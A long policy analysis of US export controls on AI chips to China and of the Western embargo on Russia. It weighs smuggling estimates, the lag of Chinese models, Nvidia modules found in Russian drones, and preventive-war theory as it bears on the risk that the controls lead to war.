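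The evidence for Epoch's smuggling estimate is thin in places. Reported cases total nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and almost nine tenths of that comes from two cases, the American prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro and press reports about Megaspeed. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. To account for undetected cases, Epoch assumed that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate suggested by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two earlier estimates fall within Epoch's range, but the three are not independent, because one of the earlier estimates built on the other and Epoch borrowed part of its method from one of them.

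Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a larger figure. They say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The number of chips depends on how much power each type uses. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts and a newer Blackwell chip about 2, including their share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 Blackwell chips. The Blackwell chips would be equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, and a mix of the two types would fall between 1.1 million and 1.9 million H100 equivalents. The SemiAnalysis figure may also include 2026, which Epoch's does not, so both estimates could be right.

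The public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they are sent, so only China's figures count a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia as trade between Taiwan and China. They also found that servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. They value this trade at no less than about $11 billion in 2026.

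The high prices are good evidence that AI servers are reaching China by this route. The ratio of 75 is much weaker evidence, because legal sales through a third country would produce the same mismatch, and Taiwan's recorded exports are so small that almost any indirect trade would produce a very high ratio. The category also includes ordinary servers, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge. At $400,000 for a server of eight chips, $11 billion would buy only about 220,000 chips. Those would use 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts, less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatt total. The rest depends on earlier years and on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

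Epoch found a smaller mismatch on the route from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch calls this "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggling. Here too, legal trade through another country could explain some of the gap.

These figures exclude rented computing power, which is harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for anyone to rent. Chinese customers used only part of that, but if they rented even a tenth, they would have had 900,000 H100 equivalents on top of the 2 million inside China. Most of this renting was legal until November 2026, so the largest uncertainty about China's computing power may have little to do with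 smuggling.

The November rule has already disrupted both channels. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. It is too early to know whether Chinese customers will find other suppliers.

### How much more would China have without the restrictions?

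Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that export restrictions and a shortage of money to buy chips both hold back Chinese AI companies. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Lifting the restrictions would not give China seven times as much computing power.

The restrictions did reduce how much computing power Chinese companies got for their money. Epoch reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, the chip designed to comply with the American limits, between its introduction in 2024 and the ban of April 2025. Those chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. At roughly $25,000 per H100, the price implied by one of the smuggling cases, the same money would have bought about 720,000. The difference of half a million H100s equals a quarter of the computing power China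 had at the end of 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because the H20's fast memory makes it better at running models than its arithmetic speed suggests.

The price of smuggled servers is another sign that the restrictions matter. Epoch found that these servers could sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that much more if they could easily get the same chips legally or equally good ones from Huawei.

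The United States loosened its rules in January 2026. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the change narrows the performance gap between Nvidia's restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer have arrived, partly because the Chinese government has been limiting imports. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 would add almost a third to China's computing power at the end of 2025. As long as Chinese officials hold those chips back, that part of the shortage is due to Chinese policy.

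### How far behind are Chinese AI models?

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which cover a broad range of tasks.

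The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski report an example of such a lag from the British and American tests of the earlier Kimi K3. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

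Broader estimates are slightly higher. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it may reach nine. The lead looks smaller on Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 points there and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford University's annual AI Index. Under the usual formula for such scores, users would prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. Many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models compare at hacking or long technical projects.

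### Why is the gap in models so much smaller than the gap in chips?

Part of the answer is that AI improves quickly. A developer with less computing power can reach a given level later, when better methods have made it cheaper and the developer has bought more chips. If a rival learns the same methods and its resources grow at the same rate, its delay is roughly:

delay in years = log(computing power ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective computing power)

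*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If better methods also make each chip four times as productive every year, effective computing power grows tenfold a year. A rival with a fifth of the leader's computing power would then be about eight months behind, and one with a seventh about ten months. The fourfold figure is only an assumption, but methods would have to improve very slowly for a sevenfold disadvantage to mean a delay of several years.

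National totals also exaggerate the difference between individual developers. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies. It estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. If China put more of its chips into a single project, it could narrow the gap between its models and America's without getting more chips.

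Distillation also helps Chinese developers, and it works best for those who are behind, because it requires a stronger model to copy. Ahmed names an American crackdown on distillation as one of the pressures on these developers. If their models fall further behind after the crackdown while their chip supply stays the same, distillation probably contributed more to their progress than its critics could previously show.

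Training one good model also takes only a small share of a country's chips. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. China's 2 million H100 equivalents could in theory train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 31 million chip-hours, in less than sixteen hours. A model that needed fifty times as much computing would take about a month. Nobody could pool every chip in China, but the calculation shows why a national shortage does not stop one well-funded company from training a strong model.

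Running models for many users is different, because with a seventh of the chips, China can run roughly a seventh as many copies of a similar model. This is consistent with Epoch's estimate that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, although the Chinese firms' low prices probably account for some of the difference.

The restrictions modestly reduce the quality of the models China's armed forces can use. They have a larger effect on how many copies the country can run, but that number matters militarily mainly for very large uses such as mass hacking.

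### Did the restrictions speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics argue that the restrictions gave China a reason to build what it would otherwise have bought. But China's large chip subsidies and its goal of replacing imports came years before the October 2022 rules, and Huawei first released the software for its AI chips in 2018. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also notes that Chinese chip production had been under way for years before the AI boom. However, the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, so some of what China did before October 2022 may have been a response to American pressure.

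Since then, Chinese AI companies have started running more of their work on Chinese chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats it as an open question whether that claim is technically plausible. CXMT, China's main memory maker, is also expanding fast. Epoch cites projections that CXMT will increase its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

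Restrictions on chips give Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia, while restrictions on equipment make it harder to produce the chips those customers want. The customers also find faults in Huawei's software that Huawei can then fix, which Epoch thinks could eventually make its chips better than their specifications suggest. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which supports the restrictions, argues that restricting chips adds little to demand for Huawei because the Chinese government will create that demand whatever the United States sells.

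China's limits on H200 imports seem to support that view. The American government offered better chips, and Chinese officials turned many of them away to protect the domestic industry. Critics can reply that officials became so cautious only because the United States had cut off China's supply before. We would expect what happened in 2026 under either explanation, so it doesn't show which is right.

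A better test would compare products that the Chinese government already supported before 2022, only some of which the United States then restricted. Memory is a promising case because CXMT makes both the ordinary kind and the high-bandwidth kind that came under controls in December 2024. If its high-bandwidth production grew much faster after that date, the restrictions might be the reason. But the AI boom has raised demand for this memory everywhere. To attribute that growth to the restrictions, researchers would also need to show that CXMT shifted towards high-bandwidth memory faster than the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix did, and faster than it had previously planned.

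Without such a comparison, the most likely answer is that the restrictions sped up Chinese companies' switch to domestic chips and slowed the production of advanced ones. The production figures for 2026 do not support a Huawei executive's 2025 claim, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American limits. Even under Epoch's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The critics' argument would be much stronger if China built its own advanced chipmaking machines in the 2030s, because the equipment ban would no longer limit production, and Huawei would keep the customers it had gained.

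## What does the wartime embargo on Russia show?

The embargo on Russia tests whether export limits can wear down an army that is already fighting. After more than four years, Russian arms makers probably get fewer foreign electronics than they otherwise would and pay more for them, but they are building a growing number of missiles and drones.

### What does the embargo cover?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the embargo on 24 February 2022, the day the full-scale invasion began. The embargo also covers Belarus. Sellers need a licence to send Russia anything on the Commerce Control List, the main American list of goods with possible military uses, according to JD Supra's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2024). In June 2024 BIS added 522 categories of industrial goods to the embargo. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and several others have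 their own controls.

Customs officers cannot watch all of these goods equally closely, so the governments agreed on a shorter list of those that matter most on the battlefield. According to BIS's *Common High Priority List* (2024), the list had 38 items when BIS published it in July 2023 and 50 by February 2024. The top tier consists of integrated circuits, which Russia needs for guided weapons and does not make itself. Lower tiers include radio and navigation parts, bearings, and computer-controlled machine tools.

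### Foreign parts in Russian weapons

In 2022 researchers from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems and found at least 450 types of foreign electronic component (RUSI, *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics*, 2022). American companies made about two thirds of the components, HeraldLIVE (2022) reported. The full study, RUSI's *Silicon Lifeline*, concluded that the right policies could make the decline in Russia's military strength permanent.

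Four years into the embargo, Western parts still turn up in the wreckage of Russian drones and missiles. Ukraine's military intelligence service keeps a public database of them. DroneXL (2026), ArmyInform (2026) and Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, report the database's totals at three dates.

| Date in 2026 | Foreign components | Weapons | Components per weapon | Source |
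|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 5,534 | 190 | 29.1 | DroneXL |
| August | 5,816 | 202 | 28.8 | ArmyInform |
| 13 November | 6,377 | 214 | 29.8 | Jackson |

The average barely changed, so the total rose mainly because investigators examined more weapons. Counts for a single model also vary. Ukraine's foreign minister said in November that a Geran-4 jet-powered drone contains more than 46 foreign components, according to h.ua's *Сибіга* (2026). But a Ukrainian intelligence report on one Geran-4 listed nearly 100, according to Yurchenko's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026). The totals therefore don't reliably show whether Russia's supply is growing or shrinking.

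The dates stamped on parts are more informative. Of the twelve dated parts in that drone, seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. One diode, attributed to the American company Vishay, dated from mid-February 2026, and Ukrainian forces shot the drone down in August. The diode therefore went from the factory to the battlefield in about six months at most, so Russia cannot be relying only on parts it stockpiled before the war. Vishay said it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022. This is only one drone, though, and most of its parts had no date.

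Military officials cited in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026) say Russia is also raising its output of ballistic and other high-speed missiles to more than 100 a month. TechRadar's *Ukraine uncovers thousands of Western-made parts hidden inside Russian missiles and drones* reports that Ukrainian intelligence expected Russian factories to make about 11,000 strike drones in August 2026. Ukraine has reason to stress such figures because it wants tighter sanctions and more air defences. But if the figures are roughly right, shortages of parts have not stopped Russia's arms industry from expanding, though it might have expanded faster without the embargo.

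### How much supply has Russia lost?

The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) has published very different estimates of how far Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods fell under sanctions. KSE Institute's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) put these imports at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent below the level before sanctions. Risinger and Hilgenstock's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026) found that their value was down by more than half for a long period.

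Some of the difference probably comes from the data. The 2024 report drew on Russian customs records, which later became incomplete. The newer figures rely on what other countries say they exported to Russia, and those countries have reasons to hide sensitive sales. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in an earlier edition of the tracker, acknowledge that this method misses a good deal of trade. The United Arab Emirates, a known route for evasion, publishes no suitable figures. A fall of more than half is therefore probably an overestimate. But some of the fall is real. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, compared 2021 with 2024 for five sanctioned goods, including processors and transistors, and found declines in both Russian and foreign data.

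China now supplies about 75 per cent of the priority goods that Russia is known to import, up from 25 to 30 per cent before the war. In some categories, such as power converters, Chinese products have replaced nearly all the Western ones. For processors, however, it was Hong Kong that took over from Western sellers. Hong Kong re-exports other countries' chips on a huge scale, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that much of what it sends to Russia is still Western-made. Even with these shipments, Russia has struggled to restore its supply of the most sensitive chips. Monthly imports from Hong Kong barely match what Dutch suppliers alone used to send.

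India shows how quickly pressure on a third country can work. Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of Indian electronic components and navigation equipment in an average month of 2023, but $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that they could face penalties for handling such trade, and by September purchases had fallen to $7 million. *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025) similarly finds, using a model of trade between three countries, that penalising foreign firms for helping Russia impedes its imports of critical technology. China has been much harder to influence. BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly* (2026) reports that Chinese exports of all goods to Russia grew by more than 20 per cent in the first half of 2026.

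### What does Russia pay?

In 2025 Russia paid China roughly four times what China's other customers paid for priority goods, a premium of about 300 per cent. The embargo explains only part of this. Russia already paid a premium in 2021, perhaps because its companies bought better versions of the same goods. The premium doubled once Chinese sales rose sharply in 2023. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices has been below 50 per cent for most of the war.

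Other researchers also find large price increases. China's prices to Russia for controlled goods rose by 87 per cent, while its prices to other countries rose by 9 per cent, according to Fortune's *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (2025). The value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76 per cent even though the quantity fell by 13 per cent, so the price per bearing about doubled. The dollar value alone would therefore wrongly suggest that Russia was getting far more bearings.

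*Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (2025), from the French economics institute CEPII, casts more doubt on how much supply Russia lost. It finds that countries outside the sanctions fully made up the losses for two thirds of strategic products, and it attributes most of the rise in prices to exporters taking larger profits. If that is right, the embargo works largely by making Russia's war effort more expensive, and the extra money goes to Chinese companies.

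Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, thinks the costs have been real but "haven't been significant enough to halt the war". Russian companies that relied on imported parts lost revenue and profits, and many say the Chinese replacements are of lower quality. The Russian state has partly made up for this with heavy spending and cheap credit for arms makers. A government that puts a war first can pay four times the usual price for a chip that normally costs a few dollars.

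### Why is a drone's processor so hard to deny?

The AI hardware found in Russian weapons is mostly small and cheap. Ukrainian investigators have recovered Jetson modules, which Nvidia sells for robots and factory equipment, from several kinds of drone. One of these drones, the V2U, uses a Jetson Orin to find and select its own targets, according to the OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025). In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) reported a Jetson module in a new cruise missile, but said only that the missile might use AI.

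A strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 provides stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators sent a Molniya drone towards a petrol station and onboard software chose the exact point to hit. The drone hit an apartment building on the way and killed three people. Its Nvidia module had no encryption, so investigators could read its terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object to attack.

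The cheapest Jetson Orin costs $249, fits in a palm and performs up to 67 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to the technology site TechSpot. Its TPP is therefore at most 536, far below the limits in the general chip rules, so only the wider embargo bars its export to Russia. If each of the 11,000 drones planned for August had carried one, the modules would have cost less than $3 million at the list price, or about $11 million at four times that price.

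A training cluster is a much larger target for export controls. Meta's 16,000 H100s would cost $400 million at around $25,000 each. They need more than 20 megawatts of electricity, fast connections and a building that satellites can photograph. The chips also have to work together in one place. If customs officers seize half a shipment of Jetsons, the other half can still guide drones, but losing half of a cluster's chips roughly doubles the time needed to train a model.

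Small processors are even harder to trace once they are built into finished products. The V2U's computer is a Chinese device, the Leetop A203, built around Nvidia's module. A Chinese manufacturer can buy the module lawfully, and the finished computer may pass through several sellers before it reaches a Russian arms maker. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also points to resale markets as the source of such computers.

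### Can Russia train its own AI models?

Russia has very little computing power for training. In 2021 the Russian technology company Yandex had three supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. Russian buyers have also obtained chips through intermediaries. Jackson cites customs records showing that $17.6 million of Nvidia goods, including Jetsons, arrived through Hong Kong in the last five months of 2023. Even if all that money had been spent on H100s, it would have bought only about 700.

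Bloomberg reported in October 2024 on a later, larger shipment: an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 Dell AI servers to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million. At eight chips per server, that would be nearly 9,000 chips. If they were all H100s, a single developer with all of them could train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in about five months. Together with Yandex's machines, they would come to about 10,000 H100 equivalents, half a per cent of what China had at the end of 2025. Russia certainly has other chips, but it would need many more shipments of this size to become a major AI developer.

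Russian developers can get round much of this shortage by using Chinese models. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its T-Pro model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and anyone in Russia can download DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models. In instructions published on 1 January 2025, President Vladimir Putin told his government and the state-controlled bank Sberbank to work with China on AI. Chinese chips are less likely to help, since Huawei makes too few to supply its customers in China.

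### Did Moscow respond with military escalation?

The embargo began after Russian troops had crossed the border, so it did not cause the invasion. Some Russian buyers seem to have expected it. Russia's imports of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, which Risinger and colleagues read as an attempt to stockpile them. Fear of losing these chips did not deter Moscow from going to war.

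The clearest case of Moscow linking sanctions to a military step, and one that critics can cite, came three days later. On 27 February 2022 Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert, citing "illegitimate" Western sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO leaders. In March he said that sanctions were akin to a declaration of war, but added that, thank God, it had not come to that. The alert is weak evidence about chip restrictions, however, because Western governments had announced the day before that they would block the Russian central bank from using its reserves and cut several banks off from the international payments network. Those measures threatened an immediate financial crisis, while a shortage of electronics would take months to develop. American officials also saw little sign that the nuclear forces had changed their activity.

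Moscow's direct responses to the loss of technology were mostly economic. In March 2022 the government banned exports of more than 200 products and legalized importing branded goods without the brand owner's permission. A few months later it restricted exports of neon and other gases used in chipmaking. That July Putin called the near-total loss of access to foreign high technology a huge challenge, but said Russia would not give up and would find new solutions. In November 2026 Russia's Federal Security Service responded by classifying data on foreign parts in Russian weapons, according to Militarnyi's *FSB Russia Classifies Data on Foreign Components in Russian Weapons* (2026).

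The more serious military threats followed battlefield events and weapons deliveries. In September 2022, after Ukraine routed Russian forces near Kharkiv, Putin ordered a partial mobilisation and threatened to use every weapon available. In November 2024 he approved a looser nuclear doctrine and fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. He said the launch was a response to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles against targets inside Russia. BIS repeatedly extended its controls in these years without provoking anything similar.

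There are two reasons for caution. Sanctions and arms deliveries often grew at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. In June 2024, just after Washington had widened its sanctions, former president Dmitry Medvedev called on Russians to do as much harm as possible to the countries that had imposed them. Western governments have blamed Russia for arson and sabotage in Europe, and technology restrictions may have been one of several motives. Russian factories could also still buy embargoed parts in Hong Kong, so Putin had little reason to risk a war with NATO over them. He might have acted differently if the parts had run out.

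### What carries over to China?

Small processors are even harder to keep from China than from Russia. Chinese companies build the finished computers that end up in Russian drones, so export controls have almost no chance of keeping such devices from the Chinese military. The Indian episode suggests that the United States can close a route through a third country if local banks and companies fear losing access to the US financial system. The United States could put similar pressure on the countries through which AI chips reach China.

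Russia's supply problem was easier to solve than China's would be. Russia could buy most battlefield goods from a huge manufacturing country that had not joined the embargo. China has no such supplier of advanced AI chips, so restricting them can have more effect than restricting bearings or diodes. But unlike Russia, China has a domestic industry that can grow by replacing the lost imports.

An embargo on China as broad as the one on Russia would also hurt many more sellers, and China could retaliate against them much more effectively than Russia could. Before the war, Russia bought a nearly negligible share of the sanctioning countries' exports of priority goods, while China buys so much that researchers cannot identify the part that goes on to Russia.

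Russia is a poor guide to the risk of escalation with China. Both countries have nuclear weapons, which give every side a reason to avoid a direct war. But Russia had already chosen to fight when the embargo began, and its leaders could respond by spending more on that war. China is at peace, so Russia's restraint towards NATO since 2022 is no evidence about whether losing technology would lead Chinese leaders to start a war.

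## Can cutting a state off from technology push it towards war?

A government would start a war over lost technology only if its leaders expected to do worse by waiting than by fighting. Political scientists have two main accounts of how leaders could come to expect this, one based on military power and the other on trade. Critics of the chip restrictions often cite Japan, which attacked the United States in December 1941, four months after losing its supply of American oil. Supporters can point to the Cold War, when Western governments kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc for decades and the two sides never went to war.

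### Why might a declining state fight?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why rational leaders ever fight. War kills people and destroys wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win could both do better by dividing whatever is in dispute to match those odds. Fearon finds two main obstacles to such a deal. Leaders have reasons to exaggerate or hide their strength and resolve, so each side can misjudge what the other will accept. And a state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use it later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Political scientists call the second obstacle a commitment problem, and a war that results from it a preventive war.

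In Fearon's account, a declining state can choose war even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders could have promised restraint, but nobody could have made them keep that promise.

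Fearon does not think this fear caused the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and worry about the future made them readier to take the risk. Preventive motives usually add to an existing quarrel in this way.

### A worked example

Suppose that two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year. Both value the future a little less than the present, so a benefit next year counts for 0.9 of the same benefit today. If they fight, the winner takes the whole benefit for good, but the war costs each side 0.1 a year. A state with a 50 per cent chance of winning values war now at:

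(0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 4

Now suppose the state's chance of winning will fall to 20 per cent next year and stay there. To keep the peace this year, its rival can offer at most the whole benefit, 1. From next year the rival need only offer what the state, by then weaker, could expect from fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a year. All the later years together count for nine times as much as one year, so peace is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. War is worth 4, so the state fights.

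If its chance will fall only to 45 per cent, peace is worth up to 1 + 9 × 0.35 = 4.15, and the state can accept it. The general rule is that a state has a motive to fight now if:

(p − c) ÷ (1 − d) > 1 + d × (q − c) ÷ (1 − d)

Here p is its chance of winning now, q is its chance later, c is the yearly cost of war and d is the weight it gives to next year. If q is smaller than c, the rival will offer nothing later, so the last term is zero. Fearon's equation uses a single cost of war instead of a yearly one, but the reasoning is the same.

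With these numbers, even a fall to 43 per cent is enough to cause a war, because war in the example does the state little harm and the decline is sudden. If the state's chance of winning fell by five points a year, from 50 to 20 per cent, peace would be possible in every year, even though the total decline would be the same. But the rival would have to hand over 85 per cent of the benefit in the first year, when the state would have settled for 40 per cent if it had not been declining. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, lies behind several kinds of commitment problem.

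Uncertainty also makes war less attractive. Suppose leaders see a one-in-five risk that their chance of winning will fall to 20 per cent, and otherwise expect it to stay at 50. Peace is then worth up to 4.06, slightly more than war. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list several doubts a rival might have about an American lead in AI. It might doubt that AI can deliver overwhelming power, that the United States will gain that power, or that it would use it to threaten the rival's survival. The rival might also expect to catch up. Each doubt reduces the loss the rival expects from waiting.

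### How do nuclear weapons change the calculation?

Suppose that war costs 0.4 a year instead of 0.1. Fighting now is then worth only (0.5 − 0.4) ÷ 0.1 = 1. A rival can offer that much this year alone, so the state has no motive to fight, even if its chance of winning will fall to 20 per cent and it will get nothing after this year. At any higher cost, peace is strictly better. The argument from nuclear deterrence is the same, that a state will prefer even a steep decline to a war that is costly enough.

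The losses from a full nuclear war would far exceed 0.4 in almost any dispute. The danger is that leaders may expect to keep a war small. Katzke and Futerman (*The Manhattan Trap*, 2024) argue that a government facing a decisive loss of military power might risk a limited attack, using hackers or conventional weapons. But leaders would have to be very confident that the attack would stay limited. If a conventional war brings losses of 0.1 and a nuclear exchange would add a further 3, a 10 per cent chance of nuclear escalation raises the expected losses to 0.4, which removes the motive to attack.

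Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Deterrence therefore makes preventive war between nuclear powers unlikely but not impossible, and it is weakest when leaders believe their country's survival is at stake.

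### Whose decline do the restrictions affect?

The same example can support either side of the argument about chips. Suppose China and the United States each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now, and war costs 0.1 a year.

| China's later chance of winning | America's later chance | Who has a motive to fight now? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | The United States |
| 55% | 45% | Neither |
| 45% | 55% | Neither |
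| 20% | 80% | China |

Whether restrictions make a preventive war more or less likely depends on which government expects to decline, and by how much. Restrictions that hold China to 55 per cent when it would otherwise reach 80 remove an American motive for war. But if the two countries would otherwise stay level, restrictions that push China down to 20 per cent give it a motive for war.

Neither extreme looks close to the situation in 2026. The best Chinese AI models were only months behind the American ones, and the restrictions had at most a modest, indirect effect on the Chinese military. China's navy, missile forces and nuclear arsenal were growing, so its leaders could reasonably expect their military position to improve, though more slowly than it would with unlimited chips. Slower improvement gave them no reason to fight before they were ready. That would change if they came to believe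 that AI outweighed all their other military gains.

The American motive for preventive war is probably weak too. In the late 1940s some American officials and officers discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear arsenal, and in 1963 and 1964 the US government considered strikes on China's nuclear programme. The United States did not attack in either case. If American presidents are that reluctant to start preventive wars, restrictions on China cannot prevent many such wars.

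### What if leaders expect to lose trade?

Economists and philosophers have long argued that trade promotes peace, because countries that fight lose the benefits of trading. Others reply that depending on imports makes a country vulnerable to anyone who can stop them. In *Economic Interdependence and War*, Copeland (1996) uses what he calls trade expectations theory to argue that both can be right. Dependent states, he argues, tend towards peace when they expect trade to continue, and towards war when they expect their partners to cut it off.

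Copeland gives a numerical example in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), a debate about a book in which Copeland developed the theory. A country's economy is 100 units without trade and 110 with it. If the country specialises and then loses the trade, its economy falls to 85, because it has stopped making things it now needs. Copeland measures its dependence as the full 25-unit drop from 110 to 85. On these figures, trading is worth the risk only if the country sees at least a 60 per cent chance that the trade will last, since 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 85 = 100.

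Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that the country can learn to make those things again and return to 100. Copeland replies that its rivals may have grown to between 115 and 130 by then, and that a great power cares about its relative position. A target that can replace its imports quickly can recover peacefully, but one that needs a decade may fall permanently behind. China is somewhere in between, since Huawei makes AI chips in quantity but remains years behind Nvidia.

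The historical support for the theory is weaker than it appears from Copeland's figures. Copeland studied 40 periods of great-power crisis or war between 1790 and 1991 and found support in 86.7 per cent of the relevant cases. Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, points out that this method leaves out countries that quarrelled little, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. Studying cases chosen because they ended in conflict can show how lost trade contributed to it, but not how often lost trade leads to war, which critics of chip restrictions need to know.

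In Fearon's example, a state that is catching up gains by waiting, so it has no obvious reason to attack. *Growth, Import Dependence and War* (Bonfatti and O'Rourke, 2014) offers one. In its model, factories need a fixed amount of raw material for each unit of output, so the weaker country needs more imports as it industrialises. The leading country can blockade those imports in a war. The weaker country's economy grows, but so does the harm a blockade would do, and it may decide to fight before it becomes too dependent. This applies only if the imports matter to the weaker country's military strength and the leading country can stop them.

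Advanced chips meet those two conditions to some extent. But in the model, the raw materials are used up every year and the country cannot choose to produce more of its own, whereas chips last for years and China is building factories to make them. Hegemonic wars are also too rare for a statistical test, so Bonfatti and O'Rourke rely on a few historical cases, including Japan in 1941.

In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) reach the related conclusion that a weaker state, even a rising one, may choose war if stronger states limit its ability to invest in its own economy. This is closer to China's position than the oil example is, because the equipment restrictions are meant to limit what Chinese companies can build.

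### Did the oil embargo cause Japan's attack?

Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, compared the two cases by saying "Chips is like oil back then," according to Fortune (2023). Some supporters of the restrictions accept part of the comparison. The Washington Examiner's *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* calls the chip restrictions necessary but, as its title suggests, likely to raise the risk of war.

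Japan's expansion began well before the embargo. Japan invaded China in 1937 and allied itself with Germany and Italy in 1940, while the United States gradually restricted exports that had military uses. On 2 July 1941 Japanese leaders decided to move into southern Indochina, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets on 26 July, which within days stopped American oil sales to Japan. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

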